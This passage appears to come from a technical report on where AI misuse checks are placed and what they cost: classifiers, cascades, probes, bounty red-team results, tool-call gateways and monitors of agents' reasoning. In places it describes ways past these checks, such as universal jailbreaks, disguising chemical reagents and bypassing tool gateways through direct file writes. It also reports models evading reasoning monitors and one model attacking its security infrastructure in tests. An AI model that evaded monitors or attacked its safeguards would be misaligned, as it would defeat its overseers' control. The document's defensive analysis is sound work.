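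In February 2025 Anthropic also let the public attack a system with checks for chemical-weapons content for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question held over 300,000 chats with it. Four people got past all eight questions, all of them in the last two days, and one used a method that Anthropic judged to work universally.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each check contributed, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training but no checks, 2% with an input check, and 0.5% with both input and output checks. The input check stopped about 86% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the output check stopped 75% of the rest. The paper gives no figure for the output check alone, which might have caught many of the attacks that the input check stopped.

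The 23.7% estimate draws on a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, in which the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer 607. The input check therefore read about 97% of the tokens, and both checks used models of the same size. Under these conditions, the output check would use much less compute than the input check, as long as it reads each answer only once. In the worked calculation for a chat model, by contrast, the output check used five times as much compute as the input check.

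An output check that reads an answer as it is generated can still flag it too late. In one test of 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases it released harmful text before the output check stopped the answer. Counting only unflagged attacks would miss these cases.

### Four designs

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in January 2026:

- Separate checks: an input check built on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, and an output check built on an even smaller one.
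- Exchange check: the same Haiku 3.5 check, now reading the answer together with the request, and no output check.
- Cascade: a small exchange check on all traffic, which sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one built on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Probe and classifier: an activation probe on all traffic, which sends suspicious exchanges to a check built on Haiku 4.5.

In the last design, the probe's score also counts toward the final decision on exchanges that the probe passes to the classifier. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's, so a very low classifier score can clear an exchange with a mildly suspicious probe score.

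| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious failures | Serious failures per thousand attempts | Live refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange check | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

An attack method counts as a serious failure if it works on more than five of eight forbidden questions and draws out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Language models score the answers against a list of expected details for each question.

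The failure rate in the table counts the methods testers found for getting past a check, so it measures how hard such methods are to find. It isn't a miss rate, because someone with a working method can use it for any number of requests. An operator therefore can't use these figures in the break-even rule in place of the share of defects that a check catches.

### Harm that shows only in the combination

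Some exchanges are harmful even though neither the request nor the answer looks harmful by itself. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take two named medicines together, and the model answers, "Yes, that's fine." The question is ordinary, and the answer would be correct for most pairs of medicines, but the exchange is dangerous if these two interact badly. Separate checks on the request and the answer could stop it only by refusing all such questions or all reassuring answers. An exchange check, which reads both together, can flag this combination and let the others through, so it can catch more harm at the same refusal rate.

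Cunningham and colleagues' exchange check reads the request, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The server stores its work on the request, so the check doesn't reread the request for every batch. The existing input check could do this without extra training.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange check cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Reading the prompt and answer together probably explains some of the improvement, but the exchange check also used a larger model to read the answers. It used Haiku for everything, which is also why it needed more computing, while the old output check used a smaller model. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist attacks better. A fairer comparison would have included an output check of the same size that saw only the answer.

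### Where the savings came from

In the cascade, let the larger check cost 1 per exchange. The smaller one costs about a third as much and runs on everything, and about 10% of exchanges go on to the larger one. The average cost is

1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.433,

of which the small check accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%. Checking everything with the larger model would cost 2.3 times as much.

The table shows a bigger drop than that, by a factor of 5.4, from 150 to 27.8. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the updated larger check alone brought a threefold reduction, which they relate to improvements in the software that runs it. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade and everything else, compared with 2.3 in the calculation. The published inputs are rounded, so the two figures needn't match exactly. With either figure, an operator who copied only the cascade should expect to roughly halve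 the cost of checking, not to get the full 5.4-fold reduction.

The small check is the main place to look for further reductions, because it accounts for 77% of the cascade's 27.8 units. Even if it sent nothing on to the larger check, the total would fall by only 23%. Replacing the small check with a probe removes nearly all of its 77%. The larger check uses the remaining 23%, or 6.4 units, to read 10% of the traffic. In the probe design it reads 5.5%, which should take 6.4 × 5.5/10 = 3.5 units, matching the published figure. Both designs use a check built on Haiku 4.5, so this last reduction, unlike the previous one, seems to come from the design.

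Combining the probe and classifier saved less compute in live traffic than the offline tests suggested. In those tests, the best combination used about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. In live traffic, the probe sent one exchange in 18 to the classifier, so the saving was about 18-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system's total compute is roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. That percentage would be larger if the same classifier were used with a model that takes less compute to run.

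### How much 21 failures can show

The four tests produced only 21 serious failures in about 1.7 million attempts, and two of those failures occurred with the exchange check. An exact conditional test compares two designs by taking their total number of failures as given and calculating how likely chance would be to produce such an uneven split if both had the same true failure rate.

The separate checks and the exchange check failed 15 times in total. The exchange check faced 226,000 of the 921,000 attempts, or 24.5%. If the designs were equally strong, each failure would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring in the exchange-check test, for an average of 3.7 failures there. The chances of zero, one and two such failures are 1.5%, 7.1% and 16.3%, which add up to a *p*-value of 0.249. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this good or better for the exchange check about one time in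 four.

| Design | Serious failures per million attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange check | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final design had the lowest failure rate, but its advantage over separate checks is also uncertain. The *p*-value for the difference is 0.15, and the final design's true failure rate could be 1.8 times as high as that of separate checks.

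The evidence is stronger when the three newer designs are combined, which is somewhat justified because they all read the request and the answer together. They had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate checks. If the failure rates were equal, the newer designs would be expected to have 58.8% of the 21 failures, or 12.4, and the chance of their having eight or fewer would be 4.5%. This is just below the customary limit of 5%, but it counts only results that favour the newer designs. Including equally unlikely results in the other direction raises the probability to 7%. One more failure among the newer designs would also raise it to 7%, even without counting the other direction.

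The true uncertainty is greater, because the test treats every attempt as an independent trial with the same chance of success. But red-teamers send many prompts while developing one idea, and someone who finds a way through may then find a similar one. Clustered failures provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

Researchers would need roughly two million attempts on each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at *p* < 0.05. Running all four designs on the same stored attempts would be much cheaper, but testers develop their attacks against the check they are testing, so a stored attack is a weaker test of any other design.

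### What else changed between the tests

| | Separate checks | Exchange check | Cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Largest check built on | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Forbidden questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four replaced | Four replaced |
| Highest bounty | Under $35,000 | Under $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |

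Cunningham and colleagues doubt that changing the guarded model between the first two tests mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's resistance to attacks depends largely on its checks. The questions are a more serious problem because their difficulty varied widely. In the 2025 red-teaming, only four reports included a good answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Replacing half the questions could therefore change the number of serious failures even if the checks stayed the same.

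The new rules for testers could have shifted the results in either direction. Testers of the two later designs received sample questions with scoring lists and could earn more for a method that worked on every question, which should have helped them find failures. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for less universal methods, which could have lowered the number of serious failures found, since a method that answers only six of eight questions counts as one. Testers no longer had to spend credits on prompts. If that led them to send more prompts per idea, the failure rate per attempt would fall even though the system was no harder to break. The count of attempts excludes users whom the checks refused 5% of the time or less, on the assumption that they weren't really red-teaming, so it depends partly on how the checks behave.

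The fairest comparisons are between tests that used the same questions and bounty rules. Comparing the separate checks with the exchange check gives the *p*-value of 0.249 calculated above, and comparing the cascade with the probe design gives 0.51. The apparent advantage of the newer designs is therefore clearest in the comparison where the most things changed at once.

The time taken to find a successful method is another possible measure of difficulty, but it doesn't clearly rank the designs. Of the 13 methods that beat the separate checks, four worked on all eight questions and, by the testers' own account, took 27 hours to find on average. One of the two that beat the exchange check worked on all eight and took 100 hours. The cascade's five failures took 33 hours on average, and the only one against the probe design took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest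 minimum time for any design. However, minimum times favour the design with the fewest failures, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one.

The bounty programme also didn't include the strongest attackers. No participant found a method that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts outside the programme found universal methods using automated tools and substantial effort.

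New training data can matter more than any of these design changes. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes splitting about 16,000 earlier red-team prompts by date, training a check on variations of the older attacks, and testing it on the newer ones. The success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53% without moving the check, while wrongful flags on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The report warns that results from one set of classifiers and questions may not hold for others, and that attackers will probably adapt to classifiers as they become common.

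A newer check can also obscure how many attacks a cascade lets through. The cascade's failure rate was almost the same as the exchange check's, even though the small check inevitably misses some attacks that the larger one would have caught. Anthropic set the small check's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which should have kept these misses rare. But the larger check was also a newer model than the exchange check it replaced, and it may have offset the misses by catching more of the attacks that reached it.

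The tests therefore give good evidence that Anthropic could run its checks with far less compute and no obvious loss of protection, but only weak evidence that any one placement protects better than another.

### Refusals on live traffic

The refusal rates are based on much larger numbers than the failure rates, but they also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's announcement describes the final system's 0.05% as a refusal rate for harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, some of which may be harmful. The 87% comes from comparing it with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which Sharma and colleagues measured on conversations rather than single queries, with different checks. The separate checks in the January 2026 paper refused 0.073% of live queries, so the final system's 0.050%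 is a drop of about 32% from that rate.

The rates were also measured differently. The rates for the first three designs cover each design's first week in live use. For the probe design, Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic and recorded what it would have refused.

The final system would cost less than the cascade but refuse 140 more queries per million. If the separate checks cost 23.7% as much as generating the answers, as the 2025 pair did, the move from 27.8 to 3.5 units saves about 5.8% of the generating cost, or the cost of about 58,000 answers per million queries. If the two designs let through the same number of defects, the final system is the better choice unless a wrongful refusal costs more than generating about 410 answers. The worked calculation for a chat model used values of 10 and 100 for this cost.

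The average refusal rate over all traffic doesn't show which users get most of the refusals. The 2025 version raised that average by only 0.38 points, but it blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions from real users. It also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

Refusals depend even more on how much a check is meant to cover than on its design. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers several topics, including cybersecurity, and counts sessions instead of queries, so it isn't directly comparable with the per-query rates for the four designs. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it didn't yet have a more precise classifier. The company then rewrote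 the rules that define harmful biology and retrained the classifier. The resulting update, announced in August, cut flagged biology requests by about 85%. The largest reduction in the four-design comparison, from separate checks to the cascade, was about 51%.

The system now also passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so a student who asks about cells still gets an answer.

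### Repair time and gaps in coverage

Once somebody has found a way through, the harm depends on how long it stays open. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts a month and each working method remains usable for ten days. At the final system's measured rate, they would find one about every two months, and a method would be open for around five days a month. At the rate for the separate checks, the open days would add up to about 19 a month, some of them overlapping. Halving the repair time would help as much as halving the rate of discovery. (The number of attempts and the repair time are invented.)

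In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal method would be available on at most 10–20% of days. Its February 2026 risk report says the company had learned of no such public method since then. Testers in its bounty programme, which by then paid up to $45,000 and had more than 100 active testers a month, found methods privately, as did other outside testers. Fixing them took longer than Anthropic had hoped. The lack of public methods is encouraging, but people who intend to use a method have a reason to keep it secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that its searches of private forums may have missed some.

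None of these results apply to traffic that bypasses the checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap in coverage on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

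## Where deployed AI systems place their checks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two sets of checks. One looks for users who want help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks. The other looks for harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take, a kind of defect that Anthropic's red-team tests didn't cover.

### OpenAI's checks on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection against misuse: the model's own refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and offline detection that looks for attackers afterwards. The classifiers have included activation probes since GPT-5.6, the previous generation. Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On prompts like these, the classifiers can therefore add at most 8.5 percentage points to the catch rate, down from 41 with GPT-5.6 Sol.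 Under the break-even rule, this smaller gain would make the classifiers harder to justify if the harm from an escape stayed the same, but an escape from a more capable model can do more harm.

OpenAI's 2025 system cards described a two-tier check for biology. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange is about biology, and if so, a reasoning model that uses more compute judges whether the answer is dangerous. The topic alone triggers the second check, so a student's homework question reaches it just as a weapons question does. As in any cascade, the compute stays manageable only if the first check passes on little traffic, so the topic has to be rare. The design is vulnerable to disguised topics, as when attackers renamed chemical reagents "food flavorings". OpenAI's launch announcements for Astra don't mention the two tiers or give thresholds or false-positive rates for any classifier.

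The second set of checks covers every use of Astra by outside customers that involves tool calls. Classifiers read the model's written reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no figure for the monitoring's "significant compute cost". In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops, presumably because there may be no person available to ask. A false alarm therefore does much more harm to those customers, and the threshold rule would give them a higher threshold. The announcements contain no information about whether they have one.

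OpenAI warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Repeated checking would cause such interruptions even with a very accurate monitor. A monitor that wrongly flagged one action in 10,000 would have almost a 10% chance of interrupting a task with 1,000 actions.

OpenAI uses a longer chain of checks inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes first, then a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the internal monitoring alerts people who can stop a workload. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its probe and classifier, which look only for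 weapons information, so the difference mostly reflects what each system has to find.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only as long as that reasoning reveals misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning includes incriminating information less often than its predecessor's did, and that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when testers told it to evade the monitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, notes that the newest version evades this kind of monitoring even better in some tests. In most of these tests, people told the model to hide, so the results don't show that it does so in ordinary use. But they do mean that an unchanged monitor's catch rate can fall when the company updates the model. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch particular sabotage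 attempts.

### Different thresholds for different users

For users that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring takes more context into account. The threshold rule supports this. Suppose a request is harmful 1% of the time when it comes from an average user, and the odds are 20 times higher for an account with a suspicious history. The probability for that account is then about 17%. With a cut-off of 10%, the operator should answer the average user and refuse the suspicious one. If it treated both the same way, it would either refuse many harmless people or let through more harm.

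OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, for example on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The reason is that the same answer may do more harm to a teenager. Under the rule, a more harmful escape calls for a lower cut-off.

Another safeguard, which OpenAI calls safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations. It addresses cases of self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It can affect the next answer, unlike a review of the logs.

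### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's live checks on weapons information use the probe and classifier described above, and on its Fable models a flagged request goes to a less capable model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a further Anthropic check, in which Claude assesses the conversation right after each response is delivered. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

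This check takes little compute because of its position. The server still has its computations for the conversation in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. A separate check would have to process the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of compute when prompts are long.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, since Anthropic's weapons checks would refuse only about 0.05% of queries, but it is tolerable for a check that only selects conversations for human review. Even so, if 100 conversations in a million were high-priority, reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms alongside 94 correct flags, so they need the priority score to decide which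 to read first.

The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both miss. An attack that misleads the model during the conversation could also mislead it when it assesses the conversation, because the same model reads the same text. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. That is better evidence of its value than the 78% agreement.

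Google uses activation probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose tests informed that deployment, studied only probes that read the prompt and left probes on the model's answers to future work. They write that a high enough score can trigger a "misuse mitigation", which could be a refusal, a second check or something else. Their results supported sending uncertain prompts to a language model, but they mention only the probes when they describe the deployment, which doesn't establish that the live system has a second stage.

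### Hosted services and open toolkits

Companies that build on somebody else's model can buy checks or install free ones. Microsoft and AWS sell filters for requests and answers that let customers choose whether to hold text back until the scan finishes or show it sooner. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of the controls on AI agents, describes two Microsoft services that check agents. Microsoft Foundry applies checks when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds. Agent 365 routes calls to registered tools through a gateway, a program that enforces the customer's rules at the moment of the call.

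With the open toolkits, the developer decides much of the design.

| Toolkit | What it checks | What runs next | What happens to flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Requests and answers | Nothing, unless the developer adds it | The developer decides |
| NeMo Guardrails | Requests, answers and tool calls | Whatever sequence the developer writes | The developer decides |
| LlamaFirewall | Jailbreaks, departures from the agent's goal, and insecure code | Several detectors, each for a different danger | The developer decides |
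| AgentTrust | Tool calls before they run | A language model, if the rules give an unclear result | Warn, block or ask for review |

Yang, who built AgentTrust, criticizes the others for reading commands as text. Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding words, although the deletion is irreversible in any context. An attacker can also get past simple patterns by storing the name of the delete command in a variable. AgentTrust therefore rewrites commands in nine ways to expose such tricks before applying its rules. It can also suggest a safer command, such as one that gives fewer people permission to change a file.

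Unlike Anthropic's second stage, AgentTrust's can't clear a false alarm. Its language model examines an action only if the rules mark it for review, or if they give a warning and the action doesn't complete a known attack sequence. The software then keeps the more severe of the two verdicts. The second stage can therefore catch more harm among the unclear cases, but it never examines anything the rules allowed. Anthropic's classifier can clear an exchange that the probe flagged, an ability developers need if they are adding a second stage to reduce false alarms.

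An operator also has to decide what happens when a check fails to respond. AgentTrust defaults to a review if its language model is unreachable. This prevents an outage from letting everything through, but a long outage could create more reviews than people can handle.

OpenAI also publishes a free moderation model, which reads a policy written by the developer and reasons about whether a text breaks it. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the version with about 20 billion parameters scored as well as the version with about 120 billion on two ordinary moderation tests. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning can take a lot of time and computing. The model therefore seems best suited to new policies that have no collected examples yet, and to the second stage of a cascade.

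### Which of an agent's actions a check can see

A check on tool calls works only if harmful actions go through it. An agent's program can also write a file directly, open a network connection or start another program that keeps running after the tool call ends. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 such paths from a model's decision to its effect and worked out which paths each of eight designs could check. The designs differ mainly in whether the check sits in a gateway, the harness (the software that runs the model's tool calls) or the kernel (the core of the operating system).

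| Position of the check | Paths checked, of 15 | Paths blocked without a check | Paths that depend on the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness's own permission check | 5 | 0 | 1 |
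| Harness's permission check plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to a harness check covers no additional paths, because the harness check already covers the calls that reach the gateway. The designs above the kernel all miss the same five paths, so combining them doesn't close those gaps. A kernel check covers nearly every path but provides less context. It can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call led to it or what the agent was trying to do. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs.

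Toyoda and colleagues classified roughly 50 configurations of products and research systems, mostly from documentation and source code. They classified about 20 as gateways, and NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall as checks inside the agent's process. Of these systems, only ActPlane enforced rules in the kernel.

They then tested all eight designs with a fixed set of 15 actions and used a separate sensor in the kernel to record what really happened. The harness check combined with a gateway covered the seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included file writes and network connections, took effect without any check. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but missed all seven tool calls because it had no sensor at the right place. If the results can be added, the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

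The test replayed fixed actions without a language model, so it doesn't show how often real agents use each path. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the table comes from analysis. According to the analysis, a harness check should cover programs that the agent launches, but in the runs those launches bypassed it, perhaps because the test started them in some other way. Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage rather than catch rates, so a checked action may still be a harmful one that the check allows.

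A gateway's overall catch rate is the share of harmful actions that go through it multiplied by the share of those it catches. If 60% of harmful actions go through the gateway and it catches 95% of them, the overall rate is 57%. Improving the check from 95% to 99% would add about two percentage points, while raising the share of harmful actions that go through it from 60% to 80% would add 19.

Agents may also change routes when a check stops them, like the opponents in the inspection games. OpenAI tested what its models do after its automatic reviewer rejects an action: stop, look for a safer alternative, retry something similar, or exploit a weakness in the setup to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. In another test, with very hard hacking tasks and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra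 in none. A company that measures a check's coverage on a well-behaved model should therefore expect lower coverage on a model that looks for other routes.

Operators can also block a path instead of checking it. The network restrictions in the table do this, and so do the sandboxes for Claude Code and Codex, which limit what the agent's programs can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandbox containment as its first safeguard during research. Blocking requires no judgment about individual actions, so it misses no defects on the path it closes, but it also stops every harmless action there.

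### After delivery

Companies use their logs to act on accounts and improve the live checks. OpenAI uses offline detection to find attackers it can disrupt. Anthropic bans accounts, passes high-priority conversations to human reviewers and has used self-assessment to improve its other classifiers.

Privacy limits this kind of review. Some business customers don't allow the provider to keep their conversations, so there are no logs to review, even when a later check would otherwise be better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic began a public test in November of a service that detects misuse for such customers without retaining their data.

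### Withholding the model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This disposition applies to the whole product, as when a factory stops shipping because no affordable inspection makes the goods safe enough.

The worked calculation for a chat model compared only plans that deliver answers, not the option of withholding the model. Its strictest plan let through 4 defects per million requests. If each answer is worth 10 cents to users and the company together, a million answers are worth $100,000, and withholding the model is better if each escaped defect does more than $25,000 of harm. If harmful requests were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would be $2.5 million. A filter that halved the escapes would double either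 threshold, so it makes sense to make release conditional on better filters. The filters may also need to refuse fewer harmless requests, since those refusals reduce the value of releasing the model.

Restricted access is a milder version. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists it as one of five current practices, along with filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring, and evaluating models before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, then planned to offer the advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first. Choosing the users lowers the base rate of harmful requests, so the same checks let fewer defects through.

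### Practice compared with theory

The inspection models make several predictions about where checks should go. If a deployed system matches a prediction, that doesn't show that the company used such a model, because other motives can lead to the same design.

| Prediction | What companies do | Result | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything at a position, or nothing | OpenAI monitors all external tool use of Astra; Anthropic runs its probe on all traffic | Matched for automatic checks | Unchecked traffic would attract attackers and be hard to defend to regulators |
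| Check late when harm shows late | OpenAI combines signals across conversations; Anthropic reads requests with answers and assesses finished conversations | Matched at OpenAI and Anthropic, not determinable at Google | Late checks can reuse the server's work and don't delay the answer |
| Screen cheaply first | OpenAI and Anthropic run fast classifiers or probes before costlier models | Matched | Speed, and a shortage of human reviewers |
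| Drop redundant checks | Companies keep refusals, classifiers and log reviews that overlap | Not determinable | Insurance against failures, and promises in safety frameworks |
| Check before irreversible tool calls | Claude Code's auto mode, Microsoft's services and AgentTrust check calls before they run | Matched | A tool call is an easy place to insert a check |
| Check before other irreversible actions | Most agent controls miss direct file writes and some network connections | Contradicted | Kernel checks are hard to install, and sandboxes may block the action instead |

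Human review doesn't follow the all-or-nothing pattern, since people read only a small share of conversations, but the theory allows this exception when inspectors are scarce. Running a lightweight automatic check on a random 40% of similar traffic would contradict the theory, and none of the designs described here does that.

The evidence on late checks is harder to interpret. Anthropic's self-assessment runs after the answer, where it needs the least computing and never makes a user wait, so the company might have chosen that position even if harm were just as visible in the request. The exchange check is better evidence that seeing the answer helps reveal harm, because Anthropic initially accepted 50% more computing to read the request and the answer together. Google may probe prompts because it believes cyberattack requests are recognizable early, or simply because it wants to stop them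 before the model starts writing.

To judge whether a check is redundant, outsiders would need to know what it catches that the others miss, and companies seldom publish this. The answer can also change when a model is updated. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organization tested versions of the model with and without OpenAI's biology classifiers, using requests for help with evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same test. With all production safeguards on, every version refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

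Anyone who had tested only the complete system would have seen no change. The classifiers might have looked redundant on this test before the failure, but during the failure they blocked nearly all the harmful requests that were stopped. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests, the model currently refuses all of them, and there is a 5% chance that the next version refuses none. The classifier currently stops nothing that the model would not refuse, but with the next version it is expected to stop an additional 4.5% of all harmful requests, not far below the 6% that the input check added in the worked calculation. An operator who estimates a check's value from current traffic alone would miss this expected benefit.
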